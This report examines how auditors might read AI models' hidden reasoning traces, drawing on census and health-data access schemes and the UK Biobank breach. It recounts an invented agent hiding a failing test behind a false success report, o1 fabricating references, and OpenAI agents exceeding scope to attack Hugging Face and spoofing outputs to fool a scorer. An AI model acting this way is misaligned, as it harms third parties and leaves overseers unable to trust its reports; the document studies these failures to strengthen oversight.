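# Tiered access arrangements that let auditors inspect hidden model reasoning

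## Hidden reasoning and the auditors who ask to read it

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI tells developers to expect traces of a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which sell the strongest models, keep the traces private. Auditors, the people or organisations outside a company that test its claims about its models, want to read them because they sometimes contain evidence of deception or cheating that the final answer leaves out.

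Tiered access is one way to let auditors read hidden reasoning. Different readers get different amounts of the material, and the conditions become stricter as the material becomes more sensitive. Census and health offices have long used similar arrangements to give researchers access to confidential records.

### What the trace holds and the answer leaves out

In an invented example, a company asks a coding agent, a model that edits and runs software on its own, to repair a billing program so that all forty of its tests pass. The agent gets thirty-nine to pass, then writes in its trace: "Test 17 still fails on leap years and I can't find the cause. If I mark it as skipped, the run comes out green and nobody will look." It marks the test as skipped and reports in its answer that the billing program works and the test run is clean.

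The raw trace is the text as the model wrote it, including the remark that nobody will look. The summary is a shorter version for the user, which here might read "Worked through the remaining failures and tidied the test suite." The final answer is the message at the end. A transcript is the full record of the run, including its prompts, raw trace, actions and outputs. An engineer who checked the code would find the skipped test, but could not tell from the code alone whether the agent had skipped it carelessly or to hide a failure. An auditor investigating deception needs to know which.

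A real case with less at stake appears in the system card (the safety report released with a model) for OpenAI's o1 (OpenAI, 2024). In a conversation about brownie recipes, a user asked for more references. The model wrote in its trace that it could not retrieve actual web addresses and so should format plausible ones. It then listed twelve references in its answer, none of which existed. OpenAI also ran an automated monitor over 102,443 traces and answers to artificial prompts. The monitor flagged 0.79% as deceptive, and in about half of those the trace contained some sign that the model knew its answer was wrong. These figures are rough because the monitor was itself a language model, and it was right 92% of the time on a small validation set.

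*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why a model's reasoning trace can reveal an intention to misbehave. Developers reward the final result and mostly leave the trace alone, so the trace can contain things that the rewards discourage in answers. Hard tasks also force the model to write out some of its working. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, information can pass from later layers back to earlier ones only through the text the model has already written, so a long enough chain of steps has to go through that text.

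A reasoning trace can be incomplete. Korbak and colleagues warn that the incriminating part of the reasoning may stay inside the network while the written part looks harmless. An admission in a trace is good evidence that something went wrong, but auditors can infer much less from a clean one.

The summary is an even poorer source. At Anthropic, a different model from the one the customer is using writes it, according to *Thinking*, the company's current guide for developers. Anthropic says the summary preserves the key ideas. OpenAI trained its o1 summariser to avoid disallowed content, such as criminal advice, and found that the summary contained such content when the answer did not in only 0.06% of cases. That should reassure users more than auditors, because OpenAI did not report how often summaries keep admissions like the one about Test 17, and a summariser trained to leave out disallowed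 content might well drop them too. Outsiders cannot check this. Asimov's Addendum's *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* pointed out in 2025 that they had no tools for assessing how faithful a summary was to the full trace.

### How companies came to withhold it

The practice of hiding a model's reasoning from users dates from 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1. ChatGPT users saw a summary of the reasoning. Developers using the API, the interface through which other software calls the model, saw no summary but still paid for every hidden token. The developer Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, called this "a frustrating detail".

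OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), gave monitoring as the main reason for hiding the traces. OpenAI hoped one day to check them for signs that a model was manipulating a user, and thought this would work only if the model had "freedom to express its thoughts in unaltered form". That meant OpenAI could not train the traces to follow company policy. Without such training, they may contain unsafe or embarrassing material, which OpenAI did not want users to see. The announcement also mentioned user experience and competitive advantage, without elaborating, and conceded that the decision had disadvantages.

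Korbak and colleagues, a group that includes outside evaluators as well as company staff, took the monitoring argument for hiding traces seriously, which suggests it is more than cover for the commercial one. If users could see traces, they could spot problems and report them. The company might then come under pressure to train the model to produce traces that look safe, which would make them of little use for monitoring. The group did not recommend for or against showing traces to users.

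That argument is about showing traces to the public, and it gives a company no reason to refuse an auditor who reads them in confidence. A weaker version still applies if the auditor's report quotes embarrassing passages, because the company then has much the same motive to train such passages away next time.

The competitive reason has since become more specific. Distillation means training one model on another model's outputs so that it acquires some of the same abilities. *Preserved thinking*, a 2026 notice from Anthropic to its customers, describes unauthorised distillation on an industrial scale through thousands of fake accounts, with the model's reasoning as a particular target. Anthropic adds a safety argument that the distilled model can inherit the original's abilities without its safeguards against misuse such as cyberattacks and weapons development. The company also has sales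 to protect, but the safety argument doesn't depend on them. The notice also mentions that traces can contain private information, which is a concern unrelated to competition and applies equally whether an auditor or a thief holds the traces.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, instead let everyone read the traces of R1, a reasoning model that it released on 20 January 2025 and described as on a par with o1. DeepSeek (2025) published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, under the permissive MIT licence, with the invitation "Distill & commercialize freely!" It had already distilled six smaller models from R1 itself. According to Asimov's Addendum, the visible traces became a hugely popular feature and put pressure on Western companies to be more open. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models to make R1.

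If there was pressure, it did not last. In 2025 Asimov's Addendum called Anthropic's policy the most transparent in its comparison because Anthropic showed the full trace. That comparison is now out of date. According to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, the company switched to returning a summary with the Claude 4 models, and said it did so to prevent misuse. On its newest models, developers get no reasoning text unless they ask for the summary.

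### What each company shows now

The companies' developer documentation explains what a paying developer can read. The table below draws on the OpenAI and Anthropic guides, Google's *Gemini thinking*, DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* and Moonshot AI's *Use thinking effort*. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, both release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

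| Company and model | Readable by default | Readable on request | Raw trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | Answer | Summary, sometimes only after the customer's organisation completes verification | Encrypted only |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.2 | Answer | Summary | Encrypted only |
| Google, Gemini 4 Argon | Answer | Summary | Encrypted only |
| DeepSeek, V4 Pro | Answer and trace | Nothing further | Readable text |
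| Moonshot AI, Kimi K3.1 Pro | Answer and reasoning text | Nothing further | Readable text |

An app built on OpenAI's, Anthropic's or Google's API can show its users at most a summary of the model's reasoning, because the app's maker receives nothing more. Product descriptions can obscure this. Google Cloud's *Thinking* uses the phrase "full thinking process" for a panel of summaries in Agent Studio, Google's tool for building applications.

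The model needs its earlier reasoning to continue a long task. When the company does not store the conversation, the customer's software has to send that reasoning back with each request, which is why the customer receives an encrypted copy. An auditor with a paid account may therefore have the whole trace on disk but be unable to read it. The auditor can't reliably get around this by asking the model to repeat its reasoning in the answer, at least at Anthropic, where the system may refuse such requests. OpenAI and Anthropic also restrict the reuse of encrypted reasoning across accounts and models, and both describe these restrictions as protection against distillation.

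Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers has every token it produces. OpenAI's gpt-oss is one such model, and a developer noted in the thread *Purpose of response.reasoning_text* on the company's forum that it gives full access to its reasoning. So OpenAI hides the reasoning of only some of its models and does not treat every readable trace as a danger.

### Who the auditors are and what they can see from outside

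METR, a research nonprofit in California, tests how much AI agents can do without human help and what risks follow. Apollo Research, which began in London, specialises in studying deceptive models, especially those that behave well only when they appear to be observed. Transluce, another American nonprofit, builds tools for studying model behaviour, including software for searching large collections of transcripts. Governments have their own auditors, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US Department of Commerce. The field is small, and staff of METR, Apollo Research and the UK institute wrote *Chain of Thought Monitorability* with employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose models they also test.

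Companies have at times given some of these bodies special access, but the baseline is an ordinary paid account, which still allows a fair amount of testing. An auditor could give the agent the billing task a thousand times, run the forty tests itself, and count how often the agent reports a success that the tests do not confirm. It would see the agent's answers and actions, and it would know roughly how much the model had written in private, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all charge for the full length of the trace.

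The auditor would have a rate of false reports but little evidence of which were deliberate and which were mistakes. Summaries of the reasoning might occasionally help, but they are hard to interpret. On several Claude models, for instance, the agent also writes progress notes for the person watching it. When a developer asks for summaries, Anthropic also returns summaries of these notes, which the developer cannot distinguish from summaries of reasoning. An auditor could easily read a remark meant for an audience as a private one.

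Another weakness of tests is that models sometimes recognise them and behave differently. Korbak and colleagues recommend reading reasoning traces partly because they can reveal that a test result does not reflect how the model would act in normal use. Auditors limited to the public interface cannot make this check on the models that matter most.

A paid account also limits auditors to the runs they start themselves. Companies use their own agents internally, on their own code and computers, and customers cannot buy those transcripts. To find out how often those agents reasoned about hiding a failed test last month, an auditor would need the company's records.

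An auditor with such a question has to read raw traces held by the company, which has reasons, some of them good, for not handing over a copy. In the wrong hands, a large set of traces could help a rival train a model or expose what customers typed. The auditor still has to report a result, and a single percentage would reveal very little of the text. But readers may reasonably want to see a few of the passages behind it, and the auditor may need to keep more in case the company disputes the finding. The arrangement therefore has to let an outsider read the text and report on it honestly without leaking it.

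## How census and health offices let outsiders use confidential records

Statistical offices have a similar problem with census forms, tax returns and hospital records. A researcher studying how a benefit cut affected family incomes may publish only a few averages, which reveal little about any one family, but needs individual families' records to calculate them. Outsiders have been allowed to do this kind of work for decades. The result has been a great deal of research, some long waits and, in April 2026, a serious breach at UK Biobank, a charity that holds health data on half a million British volunteers.

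### The Five Safes

Many data holders plan access with the Five Safes, a framework that staff at the UK's Office for National Statistics devised in the early 2000s. It consists of five questions, which NORC's *Enclave Evolution*, a history of an American system for remote access, lists in much this form:

- Safe projects: is this a lawful, ethical and sensible use of the data? The US Census Bureau, for example, refuses projects with a commercial purpose.
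- Safe people: will the researcher handle the data properly? A university may have to sign an agreement that obliges it to act against a researcher who breaks the rules.
- Safe data: could the records themselves reveal who someone is? UK Biobank removes names, addresses and NHS numbers before researchers see anything.
- Safe settings: does the place of work limit misuse and mistakes? A server can block all outgoing connections, so that nobody can email a file from it.
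- Safe outputs: do the results give away anything about an individual? A trained reviewer from outside the project can read each file before it leaves.

An office can be lenient on one question if it is strict on another. It can safely give a file with little detail to people it has hardly vetted, while a very detailed file calls for careful vetting and a locked room. But the framework doesn't set how strict each answer must be, so a data holder could answer all five questions with nothing more than signed promises.

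Marcotte, Rush and Ogden-Schuette (2023), in *Tiered Access to Research Data for Secondary Analysis*, argue that researchers' promises are not enough once the data become risky. They consider deliberate violations relatively rare and worry more about researchers who forget a rule while absorbed in their work. They recommend adding controls that enforce the promises, such as a blocked internet connection or a guard in the room. They also oppose giving a trusted researcher looser security than others working on the same data.

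### The ladder of access

Most census and health offices offer several access tiers, each with its own rules on who may see what, where they may see it and what they may take away. The stricter tiers use a data enclave, which is a room or remote system run by the data holder where approved people can work on records but not remove them. These tiers also use output checking, which means reviewing everything before it leaves the enclave to keep confidential information from getting out.

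| Tier | Where the work happens | Can the researcher read individual records? | Who checks the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public file | Anywhere | Yes, with identifying detail removed | Nobody |
| Synthetic data | Usually the researcher's own computer | Only artificial ones | Usually nobody |
| Licensed copy | The researcher's own computer | Yes | The researcher |
| Remote enclave | The data holder's server, from an approved place | Yes | Trained staff outside the project |
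| Physical enclave | A supervised room | Yes | Trained staff outside the project |
| Code only | The data holder's server | No | Trained staff outside the project |

Public files are the easiest to get, but they often lack the detail a researcher needs. For example, American counties run some health programmes for people on low incomes, so someone studying such a programme may need to know which county each family lives in. Public files often omit this.

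Synthetic data are artificial records that a statistical model generates to resemble the real ones. They are useful for learning how a dataset is organised and for testing code. Findings from them may be wrong wherever the model missed a relationship between two variables, so a careful researcher asks the data holder to rerun the final analysis on the real records.

A licensed copy gives the researcher the real data under a contract. In the version that Marcotte and colleagues describe, the researcher's university also signs the contract, the data stay on a computer with no network connection, and the researcher checks the results against the rules before publishing. The researcher can work quickly and without supervision, but the data holder can see very little of what happens to the copy.

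An enclave keeps the records on the holder's machines. A remote enclave may let researchers log in from home if the holder has approved the room. Its main weakness is that they can still copy figures from the screen by hand. In a physical enclave, a guard or monitor watches for this. In the one tier that Marcotte and colleagues place above the physical enclave, researchers send in their analysis and see only approved summaries. They warn that controls this strict would obstruct legitimate research on most data, and recommend adding each layer only where the risk calls for it.

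### One project at a research data centre

The best-known physical enclaves in the United States are the Federal Statistical Research Data Centers. America's DataHub (2023), a consortium that runs data projects for the federal government, counted 33 of them. Universities and Federal Reserve banks provide the rooms and reimburse the Census Bureau for the on-site administrator.

The U.S. Census Bureau's *FSRDC Research Proposal Guidelines* (2026) include a sample timetable for a five-year study of how imported goods move around the country. The team needs records of individual import transactions, which it will link to freight surveys and a database of American businesses. A researcher would first talk to the administrator of the local centre, who usually asks for a two- or three-page outline and then goes through several drafts with the team. The full proposal has to explain why public data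 would not be enough. It also lists each dataset and the years required, sets out the equations and describes the results the team hopes to take out of the centre.

The proposal must also show how the study will help the Census Bureau, because the law lets the Bureau share confidential records with outsiders only if they are sworn in as temporary staff to assist with its work. A project must meet at least one of thirteen criteria. If it uses federal tax information, it must meet at least two, and the tax authority also reviews it. The team in the example offers to measure how far the records overstate imports at ports, build a linked dataset that the Bureau can keep, and produce new estimates of trade between regions.

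Researchers may not use the data for legal, regulatory or commercial purposes, and the Bureau expects them not to make specific policy recommendations. They may not bring in data that reveals anyone's party affiliation, and the Bureau may also reject other topics it considers sensitive. These rules help keep a statistical office out of politics, but they give the data holder considerable control over what outsiders can investigate.

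After approval, each person who will see the records applies for Special Sworn Status. Applicants give fingerprints, undergo a federal background check and swear a lifelong oath of confidentiality. Breaking the oath is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. Foreign nationals can apply, but everyone who uses a centre must live in the United States and have lived there for three of the past five years. Some agencies that share the centres have stricter rules. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Partner and Collaborating Agencies*, the Bureau of Economic Analysis opens its confidential company data only to US citizens.

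The researchers then work at a terminal in the centre, on a system that has statistical software but no internet access. The Bureau keeps names, addresses and Social Security numbers out of the centres. If a team wants to add its own data about named people, Bureau staff match the two sets of records and charge for the work. In the sample timetable, linking takes almost all of the first year. The team drafts its first paper in the second year and finishes its fourth in the fifth.

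The team must submit its results for output checking before taking them away. The Bureau mainly releases the results of statistical models, and it asks for an outline of them in the proposal so that reviewers can spot problems before the team spends years on the analysis. The team must also give the Bureau at least one technical report and one working paper.

### Waiting times, costs and closures

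Researchers apply through a portal that sixteen federal statistical agencies share. NCSES manages the portal, and its *Standard Application Process Annual Report for 2025* (2026) counts 317 applications in 2025 and 1,191 since December 2022. In 2025, reviews took an average of 53 days for applications for one agency's data, within the official limit of 84, and 129 days for those involving several agencies, within the limit of 168. Applications that also needed approval from outside the system, for example from a state government, have taken an average of 196 days since the portal opened.

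These figures cover all kinds of restricted access, not only the research data centres, and they include only the time spent on review. They leave out the months of drafting beforehand and the background check, which usually comes afterwards. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) describes more security paperwork that NCSES itself requires after approving an application. A team with no sworn members should probably allow most of a year before anyone sees a record.

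Some centres and agencies charge for access, and the Census Bureau tells applicants to ask the local executive director whether they will have to pay. The host institution bears much of the running cost either way. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Newly Available Information on FSRDC Projects Using Census Bureau Data* (2025) reports more than 600 current and completed projects, but that count is older and probably too low by now.

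Access can also stop altogether. Four of the sixteen agencies suspended or postponed some of their work on applications in 2025, mostly because they were short of staff or money. The Bureau of Labor Statistics withdrew everything except six datasets from its surveys of young people, and cancelled nearly all projects already using the withdrawn data. The tax authority's statistics division could not start projects it had approved in 2024 because a hiring freeze prevented it from bringing the researchers in. In June 2026 NSF's *Standard Application Process (SAP) Portal Applicant User Guide* (2026) still listed the tax division and the education statistics agency as closed to new applications. The American Statistical Association's *2026 Midyear Update* (2026) found that the federal statistical agencies as a whole had substantially fewer staff than in early 2025. The remaining staff have to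 cover every control that depends on a person, such as vetting or output checking.

### Working from a distance

In 2006 researchers outside government could either use anonymised data that had lost much of its value or travel, sometimes hundreds of miles, to a physical enclave, a secure room for working with confidential records. The enclaves frustrated the economist Julia Lane, who was then at NORC, a research organisation in Chicago. That year NORC built the NORC Data Enclave so that people could work on sensitive records from their own desks.

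The researcher logs in over an encrypted connection and sees the records on screen, but cannot transfer them to a local computer, even by copy and paste. Staff review the results before releasing them. NORC reports that more than 1,000 researchers and 100 clients have used the enclave in twenty years. Its anniversary history is partly an advertisement and gives little evidence for its claim that the enclave influenced health and education policy.

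NORC often hosts other organizations' data. For over a decade it has hosted databases on private investment for the Private Capital Research Institute, which gets its data from providers with contracts to protect. Josh Lerner of Harvard Business School, one of the institute's leaders, says the enclave lets the institute assure those providers that academics can use the data securely. An owner of confidential commercial records can therefore have another organization run the enclave.

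OpenSAFELY goes further and stops researchers from seeing any patient's record. A team at the University of Oxford built it with colleagues in 2020 to study COVID-19 using the records of English family doctors. The records stay in the data centres of the companies that already store them for the doctors. A researcher writes the analysis code on an ordinary computer and tests it on invented records laid out like the real ones. OpenSAFELY then runs the code on the real records, and trained staff check the resulting tables and charts before release. OpenSAFELY also publishes the code and a log of the jobs researchers have run, so outsiders can see what each team did with the data.

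An early OpenSAFELY study, published in *Nature* in 2020, used the records of more than 17 million adults to find out which groups were most likely to die of COVID-19. No researcher could have read even a small fraction of those records, so being barred from opening them did little to limit the study. The restriction matters more when the data look wrong. If the code reports forty patients with an impossible date of birth, the researcher can write more code to investigate but cannot open any of their records.

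### What went wrong at UK Biobank

UK Biobank has operated on a larger scale than any of these. *The BMJ*'s editorial *Protecting health data at UK Biobank* reports that it has more than 22,000 users in 60 countries, all researchers, who have published over 18,000 papers. From 2012, UK Biobank let them download what was in effect a licensed copy of the data, under a contract that required them to delete it when their projects ended. The downloads included diagnoses and other health information, but not names or addresses.

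Some of the copies became public when researchers publishing their code on the website GitHub uploaded participants' data with it by mistake. UK Biobank sent GitHub 80 legal notices between July and December 2025 asking it to remove material, according to The Next Web. Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online* reports that in March 2026 a reporter found one volunteer's hospital diagnoses in the exposed data using a month and year of birth and the details of a major operation, which the volunteer had supplied. UK Biobank says it knows of no case in which anyone identified a participant without such help, but relatives and colleagues often know that much about a person.

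By then UK Biobank had moved most of its users to a remote platform, which it had opened in 2021 and made the default in mid-2024. It had marked the data files there so that researchers could not download them. Researchers could still download their own results, and nobody checked whether files labelled as results contained participants' records.

On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank to say that its data were for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace. Staff then found more than 160 listings, according to a report by a UK Biobank oversight committee (2026), most of them for help with analysis or for statistics that were already public. Three appeared to offer participants' records, and one of those advertised data on all 500,000 volunteers. Alibaba, which owns Xianyu, took the listings down after the British and Chinese governments intervened.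 UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data.

UK Biobank traced the three listings to approved projects at Chinese hospitals. In two cases, the lead researcher said that someone outside the project, a postgraduate in one case and a temporary employee in the other, had used a colleague's login to export the data. The origin of the third dataset was still unclear when the committee reported in June. UK Biobank believes that in all three cases the people responsible altered the records and then exported them through the gap in the platform.

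UK Biobank had known about this gap. In 2025 it had agreed with the government and NHS England to keep family doctors' records off the platform until it could check outputs, and it was already buying an automated system to do so. It had left the rest of the data available in the meantime. The committee's report says UK Biobank's access procedures were aligned with the Five Safes, and UK Biobank did have a policy for each of the five. But its policy for outputs was to train researchers and rely on them to follow the rules, and people using borrowed logins hadn't agreed to any.

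Removing names probably prevented worse harm. UK Biobank's monitoring missed all the listings, and an independent expert appointed by the committee thought the charity might never have found out without the email. The absence of known leaks at another enclave is therefore weak evidence that none have happened. The committee admitted that its investigation relied heavily on what the hospitals said, which it had little means of checking. *Biobank's assurances get broken yet again*, by the British medical privacy campaign group medConfidential, called the review "neither comprehensive nor forensic".

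UK Biobank banned the hospitals linked to the listings and closed the platform to everyone on 23 April, cutting off analyses that were still running. It told 28,582 researchers to expect access again in early May, but the closure lasted much longer, and some of them reported missing thesis deadlines. By 22 May, only 158 of the roughly 425,000 participants whom UK Biobank could contact had confirmed that they were withdrawing.

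UK Biobank accepted all nine of the committee's recommendations, which include a dedicated security team, a review of how it vets researchers, and a campaign to get old downloaded copies deleted, with audits to confirm the deletions. The most direct fix is to check results before researchers can download them. In *UKB-RAP*, the chief executive, Collins (2026), announced a phased reopening from September in which researchers would at first be unable to download anything. Staff would then check a limited number of results by hand until an automated system took over in early 2027. UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* adds that before the platform reopens, outside experts must confirm that it is secure, and the public bodies that supply health records must also be satisfied.

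Users were still asking for access in mid-September. In November Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), a Chinese news report, described a phased reopening with closer vetting of researchers and their institutions and stronger penalties. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invites researchers to a briefing on 16 December about the reopening and what they will be able to take off the platform. UK Biobank had been waiting for the automated system partly because checking a resource this size manually needs a lot of staff. Putting the checks off exposed participants to a breach and researchers to a shutdown of several months.

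### How reasoning traces differ

These methods were designed for tables of data about people, and reasoning traces differ from such tables in three ways. First, traces are free text, and any sentence can identify someone or reveal a secret. UK Biobank withholds all free text in clinical notes from researchers for this reason. Second, auditors must often read single traces to tell deliberate deception from a mistake, whereas Marcotte and colleagues forbid researchers at every tier to look up an individual. Third, the AI company that holds the traces is also the party being audited, whereas the Census Bureau has little to lose from the findings of a study of imports.

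## What AI companies have let auditors see so far

AI companies have let a small number of auditors read raw traces since at least 2025. They have negotiated the terms case by case, so the arrangements differ in who reads the traces, for how long and with how much freedom. Most of the public record concerns OpenAI, and the most complete findings come from three researchers who spent six days there investigating how its agents broke into another company.

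### Outside tests of GPT-5

Before it released GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI asked outside organisations to test the model for deception and for dangerous abilities such as hacking. Several could read the model's reasoning directly, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). OpenAI gave them this access because a reasoning trace may be the only place where testers can detect sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) or scheming (covertly pursuing its own aims). OpenAI says the access helped testers identify such cases, but it does not say how many they found or which organisations could read the traces.

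The testers worked on early versions of GPT-5 under extra security controls. They signed non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviewed what they wrote before they published it. OpenAI also gave them selected results from its own tests. The arrangement solved only part of the problem with a paid account. Testers could check whether GPT-5 had recognised a test, but OpenAI's description mentions no access to records of how staff were using the model inside the company, which testers would have needed to find out what OpenAI's own agents had been doing.

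### METR's three weeks at Anthropic

In an embedded assessment, outsiders work inside a company with access to its internal systems, records and staff. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, identify METR's work at Anthropic in March 2026 as the first such assessment at a leading AI developer. One METR employee spent three weeks testing part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its agents, and found several weaknesses the company had not known about. A paid account would not have allowed this testing, because customers have no access to the monitoring system.

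The visit showed that one outsider could find real problems in a short time. But METR was testing the monitors, so the results give little information about how often Anthropic's agents plan to misbehave. Charnock and colleagues also point out that the visit covered only a narrow range of Anthropic's internal activity.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, from the same spring, covered agents at Google and Meta as well as Anthropic and OpenAI. According to a summary in BestHub's *Can AI Go Rogue?*, METR concluded that in February and March 2026 the companies' internal agents could have started a small rogue deployment, meaning agents that keep running without permission. METR thought such a deployment would probably fail once the company actively investigated it.

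### Six days on the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each exercise requires an agent to break into a program through one particular flaw and retrieve a flag, a piece of data that proves it got in. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the exercises are impossible to solve this way. Agents stuck on impossible ones looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered they could leave each other messages in a shared software store. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart used this message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

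Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, including what the agents had done, what their reasoning was and whether they had tried to hide their actions. They started work at OpenAI's offices that evening and took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models for the analysis.

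The inspection was meant to last two days. The researchers began with about 80 transcripts, then asked for and received about 200 more before they left. In their first draft, they told OpenAI that they could not draw confident conclusions, partly because they were unsure how staff had assembled the datasets. OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August to ask about this and continue the analysis. They then worked out that their transcripts covered only a minority of the relevant activity, and OpenAI checked and estimated the share at roughly 30%. For a third two-day visit in mid-August, the company supplied almost 1,200 transcripts, some of which the team already had. It had selected them with a simple search for agents that had used the message board.

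By the end, the team had about 1,300 transcripts with raw traces and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, and had interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. The extra visits changed the findings, because the team didn't learn until the third that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts.

#### What the reasoning showed

The traces were most useful for understanding the agents' motives. Their reasoning suggested that agents that attacked Hugging Face in the middle of a test more often wanted to learn how to fool an automated scorer than to steal the answers. Many did also hope to find answers, which is the obvious motive for attacking a site that stores datasets. But they had already worked out how to generate the flags, and they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up any such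 check.

The team took 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and had an AI model label the motives in their reasoning. The model labeled 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in answers or other agents' records. It labeled the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and the answers or records as the main motive for about 30%. The team did not have time to check these labels closely, so the figures are approximate.

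The agents also acknowledged that they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then concluded, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one agent recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part. But according to Wijk and colleagues, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main attack quickly joined in. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

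At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained false output that the agent had planted. In one, a command that should have printed REAL printed SPOOFTEST instead. The examples the team found were small trials of a technique for deceiving the scorer. The agents discussed the technique openly in their reasoning traces, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read those too. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the agents wanted to disguise their reasoning. An auditor given only the commands and outputs might have mistaken some of the false results for real ones. The team could not rule out that it had missed subtler tampering.

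#### What the team could not see

Some limits on the investigation would have remained even with more time. An unreleased research model ran about 95% of the agents involved, and the team could not query it. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and said its own researchers could not use it either. The team therefore could not run the obvious experiment of giving the agents a slightly different task and seeing whether they still attacked.

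The researchers also could not search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves. They had to ask for datasets, which OpenAI's staff then extracted. OpenAI told them the transcripts were unredacted, and they noticed nothing to suggest otherwise. But an auditor in this position depends on the company both to find the right records and to hand them over.

OpenAI also set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from the last week of that period. The agreed questions did not cover similar message boards that agents had used during training since May, or the agents' continued break-in to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. They also left out how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether OpenAI's safeguards had been adequate. OpenAI's own *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* covers why the safeguards failed and, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical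 report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), follows events from before the attack to the days afterwards. METR and Redwood's report came out on the same day as OpenAI's, 26 August, and they had neither seen OpenAI's in advance nor checked its claims. Readers therefore have to rely mainly on OpenAI's word for anything outside the agreed dates and questions.

Most of the transcripts were extremely long, often many millions of tokens each. The team of three could not read them in six days, so it gave most of the reading to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which made mistakes and belonged to the same family as some of the agents under investigation. The published report contains much less of the reasoning than the team saw, because OpenAI let the team quote only thirty passages from the agents and the team had to paraphrase the rest.

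### The September pledges

Details of the attack alarmed the AI industry, and in September 2026 the heads of two companies promised auditors much more access. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators because they were key to verifying that developers follow their stated safety practices. Sam Altman of OpenAI followed on 12 September, promising independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for the idea.

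Employees differ a great deal in what they can see, so the phrase is ambiguous. Charnock and colleagues take it to mean the access of a senior alignment researcher, or of staff who do similar risk assessments. In their view, an auditor should be able to use internal systems, read documents and talk to staff, and should get anything else on request unless the company has a specific reason to refuse. They also recommend continuous assessments, with a detailed public report at least every three months. Anthropic pledged an ongoing arrangement, which is closer to that recommendation than a visit of a few weeks would be.

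Later in September, OpenAI set out its own expectations for outside assessors, naming four areas for them to work on and seven principles for them to follow, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). One principle was that assessors should give the company time to fix problems before publishing them.

In November METR published an assessment of Anthropic's use of AI to develop its models faster. NPR reports that this raised concern about how close companies are to letting AI build more powerful AI on its own. The assessment covered the pace of progress, not what the models had reasoned about.

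### OpenAI's November pilots

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with Transluce, Apollo Research, METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks. Depending on the assessment, these organizations may see versions of models saved at different points in training, source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documents, and may talk to the staff responsible.

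Transluce has the clearest right to read raw traces. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff would spend six weeks at the company from early December, examining the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a reward by cheating). They can use a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and read the raw reasoning those models produce. They can also review some of OpenAI's unpublished tests and many transcripts from past training and testing. They can run some of their own tests too, so they do not have to rely entirely on records OpenAI has selected.

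OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce is not allowed to publish results about internal-only models, so it could find serious deception in one and be unable to tell the public. Its full findings will still go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

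Apollo Research is sending six people for four months. They will investigate whether models try to undermine the methods that OpenAI uses to align and control them, or to align and control their successors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four things they will examine:

- whether training rewards this kind of subversion
- whether demanding tests can provoke it
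- whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally
- whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it

The third question comes closest to covering what a company's agents did at work last month. The fourth bears directly on how far a monitor can rely on reasoning traces. For the first stage, OpenAI has promised Apollo access to selected models and training data, records of training changes, and behaviour that OpenAI's monitors have flagged. Apollo plans two public reports, one on training and the other on the remaining questions.

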